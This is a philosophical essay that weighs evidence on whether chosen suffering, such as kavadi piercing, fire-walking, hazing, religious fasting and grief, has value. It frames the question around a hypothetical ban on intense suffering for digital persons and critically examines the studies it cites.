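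Armband readings showed that the day was very stressful, but the researchers detected no physical damage from it. Heart rate, skin conductance, sleep, depression and anxiety changed no differently in the pierced men than in the controls, though depression and anxiety were so low at the start that there was little room for improvement. The pierced men rated their own health about half a point higher than before on a five-point scale, a change 0.61 points better than that of the controls. Their quality-of-life ratings also improved relative to the controls', but mostly because the controls' ratings fell.

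 It would be a mistake to build much on this. The two favourable results both had p-values of about 0.05, and the researchers compared the groups on seven outcomes. If the ritual had no effect on anything and the seven tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one result that good by luck would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.

The tests weren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide. The researchers also couldn't assign men to the ritual at random, and men who choose to carry a kavadi may differ from their neighbours in ways that affect how they feel a month later. A man who has just kept his side of a bargain for better health also has a motive to report that he feels healthier.

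The evidence that more pain does more good is even weaker. The researchers divided the pierced men into a low-pain group, who usually had one or two piercings, and a high-pain group, who had a hundred or more. The high-pain men rated their health higher afterwards, even after adjusting for their earlier ratings, but there were only four of them. *How Rituals of Pain Help Heal*, Xygalatas's popular account in Sapiens, instead compares "the half of the group" with the most piercings to the other half, which makes the finding sound much stronger than it is.

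Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from the pain. Xygalatas and his colleagues suggest that pain and exertion release the body's own opioids, but also that believers may experience a placebo effect and that neighbours respond to the ritual with support and respect. In Sapiens, Xygalatas describes an elderly Greek woman who had been too depressed to leave her home until her husband called the Anastenaria, a group of Orthodox Christians who dance for days and then walk on embers. They embraced her and invited her to join them, and she gradually recovered. The ritual gave her company, exercise and a place in a community as well as hot coals, so it is hard to tell which of these helped her.

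### Fire-walking and mood

Fischer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2014), in *The Fire-Walker's High*, studied a different Mauritian festival, held for the goddess Kali, and grouped people by how much they went through. The groups were 28 fire-walkers (some of them also pierced), 22 relatives who fasted and walked barefoot with them for hours but stayed off the coals, and 20 unrelated spectators. Before and after the ritual, everyone marked how happy and how tired they felt on a 20-centimetre line.

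The three groups were about equally happy beforehand. Afterwards, happiness scores adjusted for earlier answers averaged 18.5 for the fire-walkers, 16.8 for their relatives and 14.7 for the spectators. But no group's own happiness changed significantly, and the walkers weren't significantly happier than their relatives. Fire-walking may therefore have added nothing to the mood of people who had already shared the procession.

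The walkers' hearts raced more than anyone else's during the fire-walk, but only their relatives got significantly more tired, with their fatigue rating rising from 4.3 to 8.3 on a 20-centimetre line. Fischer and his colleagues think that watching someone you love go through an ordeal may be more exhausting than going through it yourself. If so, an ordeal also burdens people other than the one who chose it. Xygalatas has since written that the performers felt less tired after the ritual, but the paper reports no significant change in their tiredness.

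None of these people could answer questions while they were on the coals. Bulbulia, Xygalatas and colleagues (2013), in *Images from a jointly-arousing collective ritual reveal affective polarization*, instead studied facial expressions during a fire-walk in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique, where walkers carry a friend or relative on their back across embers that measured 677°C. The crossing takes about four seconds. Nine people from northern Spain rated the faces in video stills from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive). The walkers' ratings fell from 4.1 at the start to 3.2 at the end, while their passengers' rose from 4.6 to 5.1. A grimace can be a sign of effort, particularly in someone carrying an adult, but the walkers do seem to have had a worse time than their passengers. Any pleasure they got probably came later, as with climbers' "type 2 fun".

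### Pain and generosity

The best-known study of the kavadi, *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2013), compared donations by men who had carried a kavadi, men who had walked beside them, and men who had only sung and prayed together. Of the 86 men, 19 went through the painful ritual, according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*. The researchers paid each man about two days' wages for filling in a questionnaire, then gave him a chance to donate some of it anonymously to the temple.

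UConn Today reports that men who took part in the kavadi or watched it up close gave more than twice as much as those who prayed. Men who reported more pain also gave more. Tom Rees, in Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014), cautions that already generous people may be more willing to undergo painful rituals.

The biggest donors were the watchers, who had no hooks in them that day, as Andreas Roepstorff, one of the researchers, explains in ScienceNordic's *Extreme rituals enhance social cohesion*. For the removal test, this means that a person doesn't have to be in pain to be generous after a kavadi. It may still help to see someone else in pain, or to remember being in pain, since the watchers had been through the ritual themselves in earlier years. Watchers are presumably moved by the belief that the participant is suffering, so a convincing actor would have the same effect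 until somebody found out.

Experiments on charity avoid the problem that people who choose a painful ritual may differ from those who don't. *The Martyrdom Effect* (Olivola and Shafir, 2011) reports five experiments, one using real money and real pain, which found that people will contribute more to a cause when they expect contributing to be painful and effortful rather than easy and enjoyable. This supports the idea that people see a sacrifice as more meaningful when it hurts. But effort and pain often go together in fundraising, and events such as sponsored runs rarely cause severe pain.

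### Costly signals

Anthropologists mainly explain painful rituals as costly signals of loyalty. A community whose members help one another attracts free-riders, who take the help and give nothing back. Anybody can claim to be loyal, so members put more trust in those who have gone through a painful ritual.

It isn't obvious why this works, because a free-rider can have his cheeks pierced too. The anthropologist Richard Sosis suggests that committed members find the ritual less of a burden because they have grown up with it. Kundtová Klocová and her colleagues propose instead that committed members expect a larger benefit. They hope for a blessing as well as their neighbours' trust, while an unbeliever expects only the trust.

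A little algebra shows how this would keep free-riders out. Call the value of being trusted *T*, the value of the expected blessing *S* and the cost of the ritual *C*. A believer takes part if *T* + *S* is greater than *C*, and an unbeliever only if *T* alone is. The ritual therefore separates them when

*T* < *C* < *T* + *S*.

Suppose trust is worth 5 and the blessing 6. If the burden *C* is 8, the believer comes out 3 ahead and the free-rider 3 behind. Any *C* between 5 and 11 would also work. Money, time or hard work adding up to 8 would keep the free-rider away just as well as pain.

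Kundtová Klocová and her colleagues tested their proposal on 369 Mauritians, some of them Tamils and the rest mostly Christians who don't perform the kavadi. They showed each person a photograph of someone either taking part in the ritual or hiking with a heavy backpack, and asked about the burdens and benefits of doing the same.

The Tamils expected the kavadi to be more expensive but less painful than the Christians did. In the statistical model, Tamils had a 76% chance of putting the price above 4,000 rupees, compared with 54% for Christians, and a 77% chance of saying it would hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41% for Christians. The Tamils also listed more benefits, above all closeness to God and purification, and were more confident that the ritual would help with illness and money troubles. The two groups' estimates for the hike were much more alike.

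These results fit the idea that believers take part because they expect more from the ritual. They fit Sosis's suggestion less well, because committed members rated the kavadi as less demanding only in pain and effort, which their culture encourages them to play down. The first idea also led the researchers to expect that believers would think a more intense kavadi brings greater benefits, but the most common answer in both groups was that it would make no difference. The researchers suspect that the photographs already showed as much hardship as their mostly middle- and upper-class participants thought proper. A performance that is too extreme can also look insincere. Even so, if believers don't think that more pain brings more benefit, they might lose less from a limit on the pain than outsiders assume.

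Xygalatas told PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals* (2022) that richer participants carry larger and more expensive offerings, while those who can't afford them have more piercings, and have them more often. This is good evidence that spending money can replace some of the pain as a way to show devotion. It is also a reason to worry about a limit on suffering. Pain is as available to the poor as to the rich, and if poor devotees could no longer show their devotion by enduring it, the rich might be the only people who could afford to look devout.

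Time and effort would be fairer substitutes for pain. Kundtová Klocová and her colleagues mention reciting the Vedas, the Hindu scriptures, which is easy for someone who has spent years memorising them and impossible for an impostor. They also cite research on Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, in which religious members who attended communal rituals contributed more in an economic game than members of secular kibbutzim. Some signals take even less effort. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* describes the Tyvans of southern Siberia, who burn incense and leave food, money or tobacco for local spirits at stone cairns. Tyvans see people who regularly make these painless offerings as more trustworthy.

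### Effort justification

Many people who have been through an ordeal say it was worth it. Effort justification gives a reason to doubt them. A person who has suffered for something worthless finds it more comfortable to decide that it was valuable than to admit to a foolish mistake.

In the classic 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited female students to join a group that discussed the psychology of sex. Some of the women first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, others read much milder words, and the rest joined without any test. All of them then listened to a deliberately tedious recording of what they thought was their new group discussing the sexual behaviour of animals. The women who had the embarrassing initiation liked the discussion and the group best.

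Because Aronson and Mills decided who got which initiation, the women's earlier enthusiasm can't explain the difference. A pilgrim's testimony that the hooks were worth it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as are a climber's fond memories of a dreadful expedition. But effort justification is weak evidence that the pilgrim is wrong. The students' group was boring, but a pilgrim's community may be worth belonging to. In the 2025 study, the Tamils still gave a higher estimate of the benefits after the researchers allowed for people's own experience of the kavadi, so that estimate can't simply be an excuse for past pain. They may have learned it as children, though that wouldn't make it true either.

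A defender of ordeals could even welcome effort justification. If suffering for a good group makes people love it, the suffering has done something useful. But that would make the suffering a means to an end, and a milder experience could replace it. Aronson and Mills produced their effect with a few minutes of embarrassment, which falls below any sensible threshold for intense suffering.

### Hazing

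Hazing puts newcomers to a group through unpleasant and apparently pointless ordeals, so it is an obvious place to check whether suffering turns strangers into friends. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Cimino and Thomas followed six sets of recruits to an American college fraternity. The recruits filled in surveys at five points during a ten-week induction, rating how harsh it was, how much fun they were having and how close they felt to one another.

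The recruits did grow closer, but the harshness of the hazing had little to do with it. Aldo Cimino said in The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) that severity had slight positive relationships with solidarity, "dwarfed" by the effect of having fun. The researchers studied only one fraternity and couldn't compare its recruits with others who joined without hazing. Still, the study is much closer to real life than a short laboratory experiment, and it gives little support to the idea that misery is what holds such groups together.

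Perhaps the people doing the hazing care about the misery for its own sake. In *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (2026), Cimino and Thomas propose that hazers have a rough total of unpleasantness in mind and keep adding ordeals until they reach it. They support this with a thought experiment that is almost exactly the removal test. One fraternity that Cimino studied made recruits do exhausting exercises. Cimino and Thomas expect that if those exercises became effortless but still burned as much energy, the members would look for something else that hurt.

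They then surveyed 275 members of three other fraternities, who imagined running a fictional fraternity's initiation. Most agreed that they could replace any of four ordeals, such as an ice bath or a paddling, with something else. Members of the first fraternity designed replacements meant to be equally unpleasant, but were only slightly inclined to think them effective, with average ratings between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 7. Ratings fell only a little, to between 4.4 and 4.5, when they imagined a much less unpleasant version. A much more unpleasant version received the lowest ratings, between 3.2 and 3.5.

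These members seem to have been willing to accept something milder. But Cimino and Thomas warn that the members may have been giving respectable answers, since colleges forbid hazing and can expel people for it. A revised survey in the other two fraternities, which asked what other members would want, also gave mixed results. It seems plausible that hazers insist on discomfort, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

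### When refusing costs too much

A fraternity recruit can leave and join another club, but some initiations are much harder to refuse. Among the Xhosa of South Africa, a boy traditionally becomes a man by going to an initiation school, where a traditional surgeon circumcises him without an anaesthetic. In most recent years, dozens of initiates have died in South Africa, many from dehydration or infected wounds.

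Clean blades, enough water and a doctor nearby could prevent many of these deaths without making the cut hurt any less. Families know about the deaths and boys still go, which shows how much pressure there is to take part. In many communities a man who has had the operation in hospital risks being treated as a boy. Nelson Mandela, who was circumcised at sixteen, recalled in his autobiography that the pain made him slow to shout "I am a man", and that he was ashamed because the other boys had seemed stronger.

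Suffering is chosen only if the person had an easier option, and it is doubtful that being treated as a boy for life counts as one. Pressure alone doesn't make a choice unfree, since people also train as surgeons partly to please their parents. It seems more important whether the group is withholding something it owes the person anyway. Nobody owes a non-climber the glory of reaching a summit, but a grown man is owed treatment as an adult whether or not he has been through a painful initiation, so a community wrongs him by making the initiation a condition of it.

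By this standard the kavadi is usually chosen. Kundtová Klocová and her colleagues report that Tamils needn't take part every year and that many do so only when they have made a vow, although others may expect community leaders to take part. Children are a harder case, as some carry a small kavadi or have a piercing from the age of seven or eight.

Many anti-hazing rules already ignore consent, because a recruit who wants to belong will agree to almost anything. StopHazing's *Fraternity and Sorority Guide for Prevention* gives a common definition of hazing that applies "regardless of a person's willingness to participate". A suffering ban could protect digital persons from the same pressure, and it might also stop them from competing to endure the most. When people admire whoever endures most, each has a reason to endure a little more than the others, and a limit could leave them all better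 off. But an anti-hazing rule restrains the people who run the initiation, while a suffering ban would also stop a lone pilgrim whom nobody had pressured.

### A kavadi that could not hurt

A group could probably get the same trust from a sacrifice that doesn't hurt. Rich devotees earn it with expensive offerings and Tyvans with incense, and under the theory of costly signals, the sacrifice only has to be large enough to deter free-riders. Digital persons might not need such signals if they could let others inspect their motives directly. A legal limit on pain would hide some differences in how much people would have accepted, but they could still distinguish themselves by giving more time or money.

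Participants might not accept a painless version as the same ritual. Franchina (2021), in *Ritual pain*, studied Hindu fire-walkers on La Réunion, an island near Mauritius, who speak of "feeling the fire". They avoid talking about pain outside the family, but the experience does not count for them without pain. They would presumably not consider a walk over cool coals a fire-walk, just as many Xhosa do not consider a hospital circumcision an initiation.

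The Mauritian kavadi is more complicated, because a devotee who feels no pain has done well. Jegindø's informants hoped that fasting and prayer would spare them pain, and a calm face shows that a man is sincere and properly prepared. But he needs hooks that could hurt him badly, even though he hopes they won't. He would probably not be satisfied with a local anaesthetic, since his calm would then come from the drug and prove nothing about his devotion or Murugan's favour.

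The removal test can easily miss this kind of value. Removing the suffering from one successful kavadi might lose nothing, because there may have been none to remove. But if intense suffering were permanently impossible for everyone, a pilgrim's calm face would no longer mean what it did. The loss would be greatest for people with a hundred piercings. Most of the pierced men in the 2019 study had only one or two, and if that pain fell below the legal threshold, a digital pilgrim could still bear it well or badly.

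## Fasting: hunger as discipline and devotion

Kavadi devotees fast before being pierced, and far more people fast than carry altars or walk on coals. *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Religious Fasting and Well-Being* (Moon, Barlev and colleagues) reports that about half of the religions in one large historical database prescribe fasting, and that nearly a quarter of the world's people observe Ramadan. Hunger is also easier to judge than piercing or walking on coals, because almost everyone knows what it is like.

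### What Ramadan requires and why people keep it

During Ramadan, the ninth month of the Islamic calendar, Muslims who are able to fast go without food, drink, tobacco and sex from dawn to sunset each day. Many eat before dawn, and after sunset they break the fast with a meal, usually with family or friends. Mosques hold extra prayers in the evenings.

Believers give several reasons for fasting. The simplest is obedience to God's command. The guide *How Does Ramadan Work?* adds that God commanded fasting to save people from themselves. Shakir (1974), in *The Holy Quran*, translates the Qur'an's stated purpose as "so that you may guard (against evil)", while other versions on quran.is have self-restraint, piety or mindfulness of God. The same passage mentions gratitude, and a person who has gone without water all day presumably appreciates it at sunset. Ramadan is also a time for compassion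 towards the poor, and Muslims pay an obligatory donation to them at the end of the month.

These reasons depend on hunger to different degrees. People can obey a command not to eat whether or not they are hungry. To practice self-command, they need an appetite to resist, though it needn't make them miserable. Fellow feeling depends on hunger the most, because it involves knowing what hungry people go through. But someone who knows they will eat at sunset doesn't learn what it is like not to know when the next meal will come.

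The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, thought feeling hungry was essential to fasting. He writes in *The Three Degrees of Fasting* that the object of fasting is "to experience hunger and to check desire". He complains about people who stock up on delicacies for Ramadan and eat as much at night as they would normally eat in a whole day. He advises sleeping little in the daytime to feel the hunger and thirst.

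But al-Ghazali didn't think hunger was enough. He quotes a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that many people get nothing from their fast but hunger and thirst, which some commentators apply to those who gossip while fasting. In the highest degree of fasting he describes, the heart also gives up worldly thoughts, and he reports the view that it is a sin to spend the day planning how to break the fast. His ideal faster is hungry but not preoccupied with hunger. If such a person doesn't mind the hunger, the best fast might involve no suffering.

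### Longer fasts, slower growth and happier people

The effects of fasting are hard to measure because people who fast strictly differ from those who don't in many other ways. In *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015) got around this by using differences in the length of the daily Ramadan fast, which varies with season and latitude. The Islamic lunar year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. When it falls in the northern summer, the daily fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is nearer the equator, and when it falls in winter, the fast is longer in Bangladesh. The difference reaches 1.4 hours a day.

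Nobody chooses the latitude of their country or the date of Ramadan in order to be richer or happier. The economists could therefore treat these differences almost as an experiment. Their basic model was

growth = *β* × log(fasting hours) + country effect + year effect.

The country effect removes lasting differences, such as Turkey being richer than Bangladesh, and the year effect removes whatever happened everywhere at once, such as a global recession. The remaining variation shows whether a country does worse than usual, compared with the others, in years when its fast is unusually long.

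It does. In 29 countries where at least three-quarters of the people were Muslim, the estimate of *β* for growth in output per worker between 1950 and 2011 was −0.127. A fast about 10% longer, roughly the difference between Turkey and Bangladesh in a summer Ramadan, would change annual growth by

−0.127 × ln(1.1) ≈ −0.012,

or a little over one percentage point. The effect reverses when Ramadan moves to winter, so neither country falls permanently behind. In countries with few Muslims, longer Ramadan days made no difference to growth, as one would expect if fasting is responsible.

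After longer fasts, however, Muslims were more likely to say that they were happy and satisfied with their lives. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found this in surveys from 1981 to 2014 that included about 72,000 Muslims in 83 countries. When Ramadan falls in summer, the extra length of the Turkish fast would make Turkish Muslims about five percentage points more likely to call themselves happy. They found no such effect among non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries.

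### What the results say about hunger

This is better evidence than any of the kavadi studies, which relied on a few dozen men who had chosen to take part. It is still not evidence that hunger makes people happy. The study compares longer fasts with shorter ones, and Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott warn that extending the result to a year without Ramadan would be absurd. It also measures how long people were supposed to fast, not whether they did. And in the latest round of the survey, fewer than 1% of the Muslims answered during Ramadan, so the happiness they reported was mostly in the months after the fast.

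Besides making people hungrier, a longer fast leads them to work less and spend more time at home and at the mosque. Factory wages rose after longer fasts while employment, if anything, grew more slowly, as happens when workers offer fewer hours. People also became less likely to rate work above religion or leisure. Some may have been happier simply because they were working less.

The economists favour a version of costly signalling, in which a stricter fast drives away half-hearted members and those who stay get more out of a committed community. As the fast got longer, fewer Muslims were active members of religious organisations, and mosque attendance rose among the people most likely to be devout compared with those least likely to be. But well-being rose among the less committed too, so better company for the devout can't fully explain the effect. Longer fasts also made people less likely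 to say that most people can be trusted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared hardship brings everyone together.

Aksoy and Gambetta (2022), in *Commitment through Sacrifice*, used the same method within Turkey but reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. An extra half-hour of fasting raised the vote share of Islamist parties by 11 percent and attendance at voluntary Quran courses by one person per 1,000 inhabitants. They argue that the sacrifice strengthened people's commitment rather than only screening out the less committed. This resembles effort justification, though the effort is real and lasts a month. It is good evidence that sacrifice strengthens attachment to a religion. Whether that is a benefit depends on one's view of the religion or the parties.

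Moon and his colleagues studied Ramadan itself, using Google searches from 2011 to 2025 in 16 mostly Muslim countries. They treated a fall in searches about sadness, stress, apathy, depression and antidepressants as a rise in well-being. Their index was 0.28 points higher in Ramadan than in ordinary weeks. When they assigned Ramadan to random dates 1,000 times, the largest effect they got was 0.26. One weakness is that Google reports searches as a share of the total, so more searches for recipes and prayer times could lower the share about sadness even if no one was less sad.

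If hunger were responsible, longer fasts should have helped more. The estimate points in that direction, but it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). The index had also risen significantly by the second week before Ramadan, apparently because people were looking forward to the month. The researchers found no improvement in Israel in the week of Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement, and a slight worsening in Utah after the monthly fast of the Latter-day Saints. These comparisons are weak because each fast lasts only about a day and the data were weekly. Still, nothing in the study suggests that hunger does much good by itself, and Moon and colleagues ask whether the rest of the practice would work as well without it.

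In a limited test of whether fasting improves character, Rabie, Rashwan and Miniesy gave people in Egypt chances to lie before and during Ramadan (*Fasting and Honesty*). Fasting alone made no difference to their honesty, but those who also had to exert themselves became less honest. One laboratory task can't show what years of fasting do to a person. Other studies have found Muslims more generous while they fast, but hunger outside religion tends to make people irritable and impulsive. Any improvement probably comes from what people do with their hunger.

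### Does fortitude need suffering?

Brady argues that people need suffering to develop strength of character, including fortitude, perseverance and courage, as well as virtues of vulnerability, such as humility and adaptability. Short-term effects on mood or honesty don't affect this argument. In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, a summary of his book, Brady (2021) concludes that "for creatures like us" virtue, and hence a good life, would be impossible without suffering of some kind.

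According to the argument for fortitude, people aren't born knowing how to bear suffering well and must learn by doing it, so they need suffering to develop the virtue. They also need it to exercise the virtue, because fortitude consists in bearing suffering well. *Not Only Coping*, an article on resilience, finds a similar pair of ideas in Thomas Aquinas, who held that weakness can supply the material for an act of fortitude and can also prompt a person to care more about what is good.

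An abolitionist can accept both parts and reply that fortitude is valuable only where there is suffering to bear. A town needs firefighters because buildings burn. If nothing could burn, the town would lose nothing by closing the fire station, and starting fires to keep the crew in practice would make no sense.

The reply is strong against the first part. Suppose that training in fortitude costs a person 2 units of suffering, and that it saves 10 units if serious suffering ever comes. The training is worth it if the chance of serious suffering is greater than

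2 ÷ 10 = 20%.

Human beings get ill and lose people they love, so their chance of intense suffering is close to 100%, and Brady is right about creatures like us. A digital person under a reliable ban would have a chance close to zero, so training for such suffering would be a waste. But the ban would have to be very reliable, because if it failed after a century, people who had never had to bear anything worse than a headache would be in agony.

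The second part is harder to answer, because someone might admire acts of fortitude for their own sake and think a world without them lacks something. But nobody thinks a doctor should withhold morphine to give a patient the chance to be brave. If fortitude were good enough to outweigh the suffering it requires, the doctor would at least have a reason to hesitate. A defender can answer that the faster chose to go hungry, while the patient didn't choose to be in pain. That difference is real, but it concerns freedom and doesn't show that the faster's fortitude is worth the hunger.

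The other virtues of strength would survive the ban more easily. Digital persons could still lose their work, their friends or their lives, so they would need courage, and they could practise perseverance on anything difficult, including mathematics. They could also practise on milder hardship that the ban permits, such as a long afternoon without water. Brady claims only that virtue needs suffering "in some forms or others", and such hardship is one of those forms.

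There is also reason to doubt that worse suffering builds more character. Brady admits that much suffering has no value. Snow (2021), in *How Good is Suffering?*, goes further, arguing that people are unlikely to gain strength from suffering unless they find it meaningful, which requires some sense of control. Her example is the prisoner in the film *Cool Hand Luke* whom a sadistic boss forces to dig a hole, fill it in and start again. The work is meant to break him, and for a while it does. By then he is too exhausted to reflect on what is happening, so he can't find meaning in it.

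Snow writes mainly about chronic illness, but an ordinary religious fast fits her conditions almost perfectly. The faster has chosen it, knows what it is for and knows when it will end. Intense suffering tends to remove these conditions, because it takes away control and leaves little attention for meaning. If she is right, the argument from virtue is strongest for the hardships the ban allows and weakens as suffering approaches the level the ban covers.

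### When religions tell people to eat

Religions that prescribe fasting usually also limit it. The Qur'an lets anyone who is ill or travelling make up the days later. In Shakir's translation, those who are unable to fast can feed a poor person instead. The same passage says that God wants ease for believers, not hardship. Children, the elderly and breastfeeding women are usually exempt too. Feeding a poor person keeps the concern for the poor without the hunger, which suggests that hunger is not the purpose of the fast.

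Yom Kippur is stricter while it lasts. For 25 hours Jews abstain from food, water, washing and sex. But in Jewish law saving a life overrides the fast, so a person who is dangerously ill must eat. Under the Talmud's rule, patients who say they need food are fed even if the doctors disagree, because people know their own distress best. If the doctors say a patient needs food, though, the patient must eat, even if willing to go on fasting. So Jewish law, like the ban, overrules some people who want to continue, but it does so to protect their lives, not to spare them pain.

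The Buddha rejected extreme fasting after trying it. In the early Buddhist texts, he lives on a handful of bean soup a day until he can feel his spine through his belly. He decides that nobody could have suffered more this way and that it has brought him no closer to understanding. So he eats some rice, and the five ascetics living with him leave in disgust. In his first sermon, he tells the same five men to avoid both self-indulgence and self-torture. He objects on practical grounds, because starvation doesn't work and leaves a man in no state to meditate. He kept a moderate discipline, and many Buddhist monks still don't eat after noon.

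The French philosopher Simone Weil is the hardest of these figures for an abolitionist, because she valued the worst suffering rather than the mild kind. She distinguished ordinary suffering from affliction, which combines physical pain, distress of the soul and social degradation. Düringer explains that for Weil the two lie on one scale, but affliction begins at a definite point, as water boils at a definite temperature. Beyond that point, suffering destroys a person's hopes, attachments and sense of self, and turns them into a thing. Yet Weil also called affliction a "marvel of divine technique", because a person who is no longer anybody in particular can be open to God.

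Even so, she didn't recommend that anyone seek affliction. It would be hard to do so, because on Düringer's reading it means being forced to endure what one can't endure, and people who can call off their ordeal are not being forced. A ban set at Weil's boiling point would therefore take away something that she thought God could use, but hardly anything that she thought people should choose. (Weil's own conduct was less moderate. She died in England in 1943, ill with tuberculosis and eating very little, reportedly because she refused to have more than people in occupied France.)

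Some medieval Christian women fasted much more than their Church asked. Catherine of Siena ate almost nothing for years, gave up water for a time in early 1380 and died that spring, at 33. The historian Rudolph Bell, in *Holy Anorexia* (1985), compared such women to modern patients with anorexia and saw their fasting as a struggle for control over lives that fathers and priests otherwise ran. Caroline Walker Bynum objected in *Holy Feast and Holy Fast* (1987) that this misses what the women thought they were doing. They wanted to share in Christ's suffering and believed their pain could help souls in purgatory.

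If Bynum is right about their aims, these fasts are the clearest case so far of people wanting the suffering itself, since a painless fast would not have let them share in the Crucifixion. But it isn't clear that Catherine chose hers, because by her own account she no longer had the easier option of eating. When her confessors told her to eat, she answered that she couldn't, and that she prayed to be able to eat like other people.

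### A fast without hunger

The Ramadan fast consists of abstaining, so under the rules someone who feels no hunger fasts as validly as someone who is ravenous. Appetite-suppressing drugs such as semaglutide come close to a real test of what happens when hunger is removed from the fast. A Muslim who takes one for diabetes may barely notice the missing meals, but still goes without food from dawn to sunset, prays with the others and eats with them at night. Judging by the research on Ramadan, such a person might well get most of the benefit.

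Al-Ghazali would say that this person had missed the object of fasting, and he would have a point about self-command, since declining food one doesn't want takes no willpower. The faster would also learn little about what the poor go through. Some hunger therefore seems to be part of what makes a fast worth keeping. A digital person might have no need to eat, and could fast in this fuller sense only with an appetite to resist. But a person can want food without being in torment for lack of it. Caesar Farah, who translated another part of al-Ghazali's work as *Abstinence in Islam* (1992), notes that even al-Ghazali favoured a mean between excess and deprivation.

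Ordinary fasts would rarely cause enough suffering for the ban to apply. The medical research that Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott cite finds that people fasting during Ramadan commonly have headaches, sleep badly and feel tired and irritable, but that few have major health problems. Heavy work in the heat is the exception, and one pair of researchers urged employers not to assign it to fasting Muslims. Going a day without food or water on Yom Kippur is harder, but most healthy adults manage it, and a ban strict enough to cover it would also have to cover the suffering of a bad cold.

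The ban would stop fasts like the Buddha's and Catherine's if they hurt as much as the stories suggest. The Buddha would have lost very little, apart from the chance to find out for himself that starvation didn't help. A digital believer who wanted to suffer with Christ would lose more. She could go hungry for his sake and give up nearly everything she enjoyed, but she could never share the worst of his suffering, which she might regard as the part that mattered.

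## Grief: refusing to have sorrow removed

Mourners choose their suffering only in the sense that they turn down relief, whereas climbers, pilgrims and people who fast seek out their ordeals. So people who defend grief have to show that it is better to grieve than not to once somebody has died, rather than that bereavement is worth going through.

A doctor might offer a woman whose husband died a month ago, after thirty years of marriage, a safe pill that would permanently end her grief. She would remember him as well as ever and still judge his death a terrible loss, but it would no longer hurt. The critic Louis Menand described a similar pill in *The New Yorker*, and Greenberg (2010) discussed it on the website AskPhilosophers. Menand's pill relieves sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite without weakening the mourner's love or memories. He also supposed that grief lifts by itself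 after six months, so the pill would only make people feel now as they would have felt later anyway.

Habib (2025), in *The Pill That Promises to Cure Grief*, writes that some mourners don't want to lose their grief, others would do anything to ease it quickly, and some change their minds from day to day.

### Why the widow might refuse

One reason for the widow to refuse the pill is that grief is the right response to her husband's death. An emotion is fitting when it is the right response to its object, as fear is to danger and grief is to loss. *Do Reasons Expire?* (Marušić 2018) contrasts grief with a fever. A fever has causes, but nothing the patient could learn would bring it down. A mourner grieves for a reason, that a particular person is dead, and would stop at once on learning that the person was alive. Whether grief is fitting is a separate question from whether it is good for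 the mourner. The doctor may be right that the widow would sleep better on the pill, and the widow may still be right that grief is the fitting response to his death.

She might also think of grief as part of loving him. Marušić cites the philosopher Robert Solomon's remark that grief is the continuation of love. In *Love and Death* (2007), Dan Moller imagines telling someone that they are the light of your life but that their death would have little effect on you beyond a few months. Anyone who said that would be hard to believe, and the widow may feel that taking the pill would amount to saying it.

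Michael Cholbi gives a widow a different reason to keep her grief. His book *Grief: A Philosophical Guide*, as the University of Edinburgh describes it, argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our identities, including some public figures we never met. A woman who has been married for thirty years has built her habits and plans around her husband, and when he dies she has to work out who she is without him. Cholbi thinks grief is a powerful opportunity to gain this self-knowledge. He uses this idea to solve what he calls the paradox of grief, that it feels bad enough to avoid yet seems valuable enough to be grateful for.

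Self-knowledge is probably her weakest reason. Someone who always knew what her husband meant to her may learn very little from losing him. If she took the pill, she would still have empty evenings and have to decide what to do with them. Cholbi could reply that the pain keeps her attention on questions she would otherwise put off. That may be true, but it makes the pain a means to self-knowledge, and a good friend or a diary might work as well. It also seems odd to grieve in order to improve oneself. Marušić says of his mother's death that "my grief was not about me", and most mourners would probably agree.

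### How bereaved people fare

The widow's decision also depends on what she would face without the pill, and people tend to expect worse than they get. Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002), in *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, studied 205 people whose husbands or wives died during the research. They had data from an average of three years before the death and from 6 and 18 months after it. Most research on grief starts after the death, so researchers can't observe who was already unhappy before it.

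They identified five patterns. The most frequent, at about 46% of the sample, was resilience, in which people had little depression before or after the death and relatively few symptoms of grief, such as intense yearning. Common grief, in which people were badly shaken and then recovered, was relatively infrequent. Some people had chronic grief, which began with the death and did not lift, and others had chronic depression that began before it. The rest had been depressed before the death and improved afterwards. Moller estimates that well-being rises dramatically in about 10% of bereaved people. According to The Artful Parent, a blog that summarises Bonanno's research, chronic grief affects roughly 10 to 15%.

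How many people count as resilient depends heavily on the measure. NEJM Journal Watch describes a later analysis of 421 people who lost a spouse during a 13-year household study, at an average age of 69. Only 8% were resilient on all five of the measures used, and 20% on none. On life satisfaction the figure was 66%, but on negative feelings it was 19%. It follows that at least

66% − 19% = 47%

of them stayed satisfied with their lives without being resilient in how bad they felt. Many of these people must have been sad while still thinking that their lives were going reasonably well, which is a condition that a questionnaire about depression can easily miss.

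Recovery also depends on the kind of loss. Moller, using research from 2005, wrote that even parents who lose a child often recover surprisingly fast. But *Prolonged grief and insomnia symptoms in cancer-bereaved parents* found that resilient responses were relatively rare and that many parents had severe, persistent grief. An elderly widow has a good chance of feeling much better within a year or so without a pill, but a parent whose child has died has less reason to expect that.

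### Moller's regret about recovery

Moller accepts that most people get over a death quickly, and finds it depressing. He rejects the cynical explanation that they never cared much. People make great sacrifices for a husband or wife who is alive, and that is good evidence of love whatever happens later. Academics who fail to get tenure also recover within months, and nobody concludes that they didn't want it. He thinks human beings just adapt efficiently to disaster.

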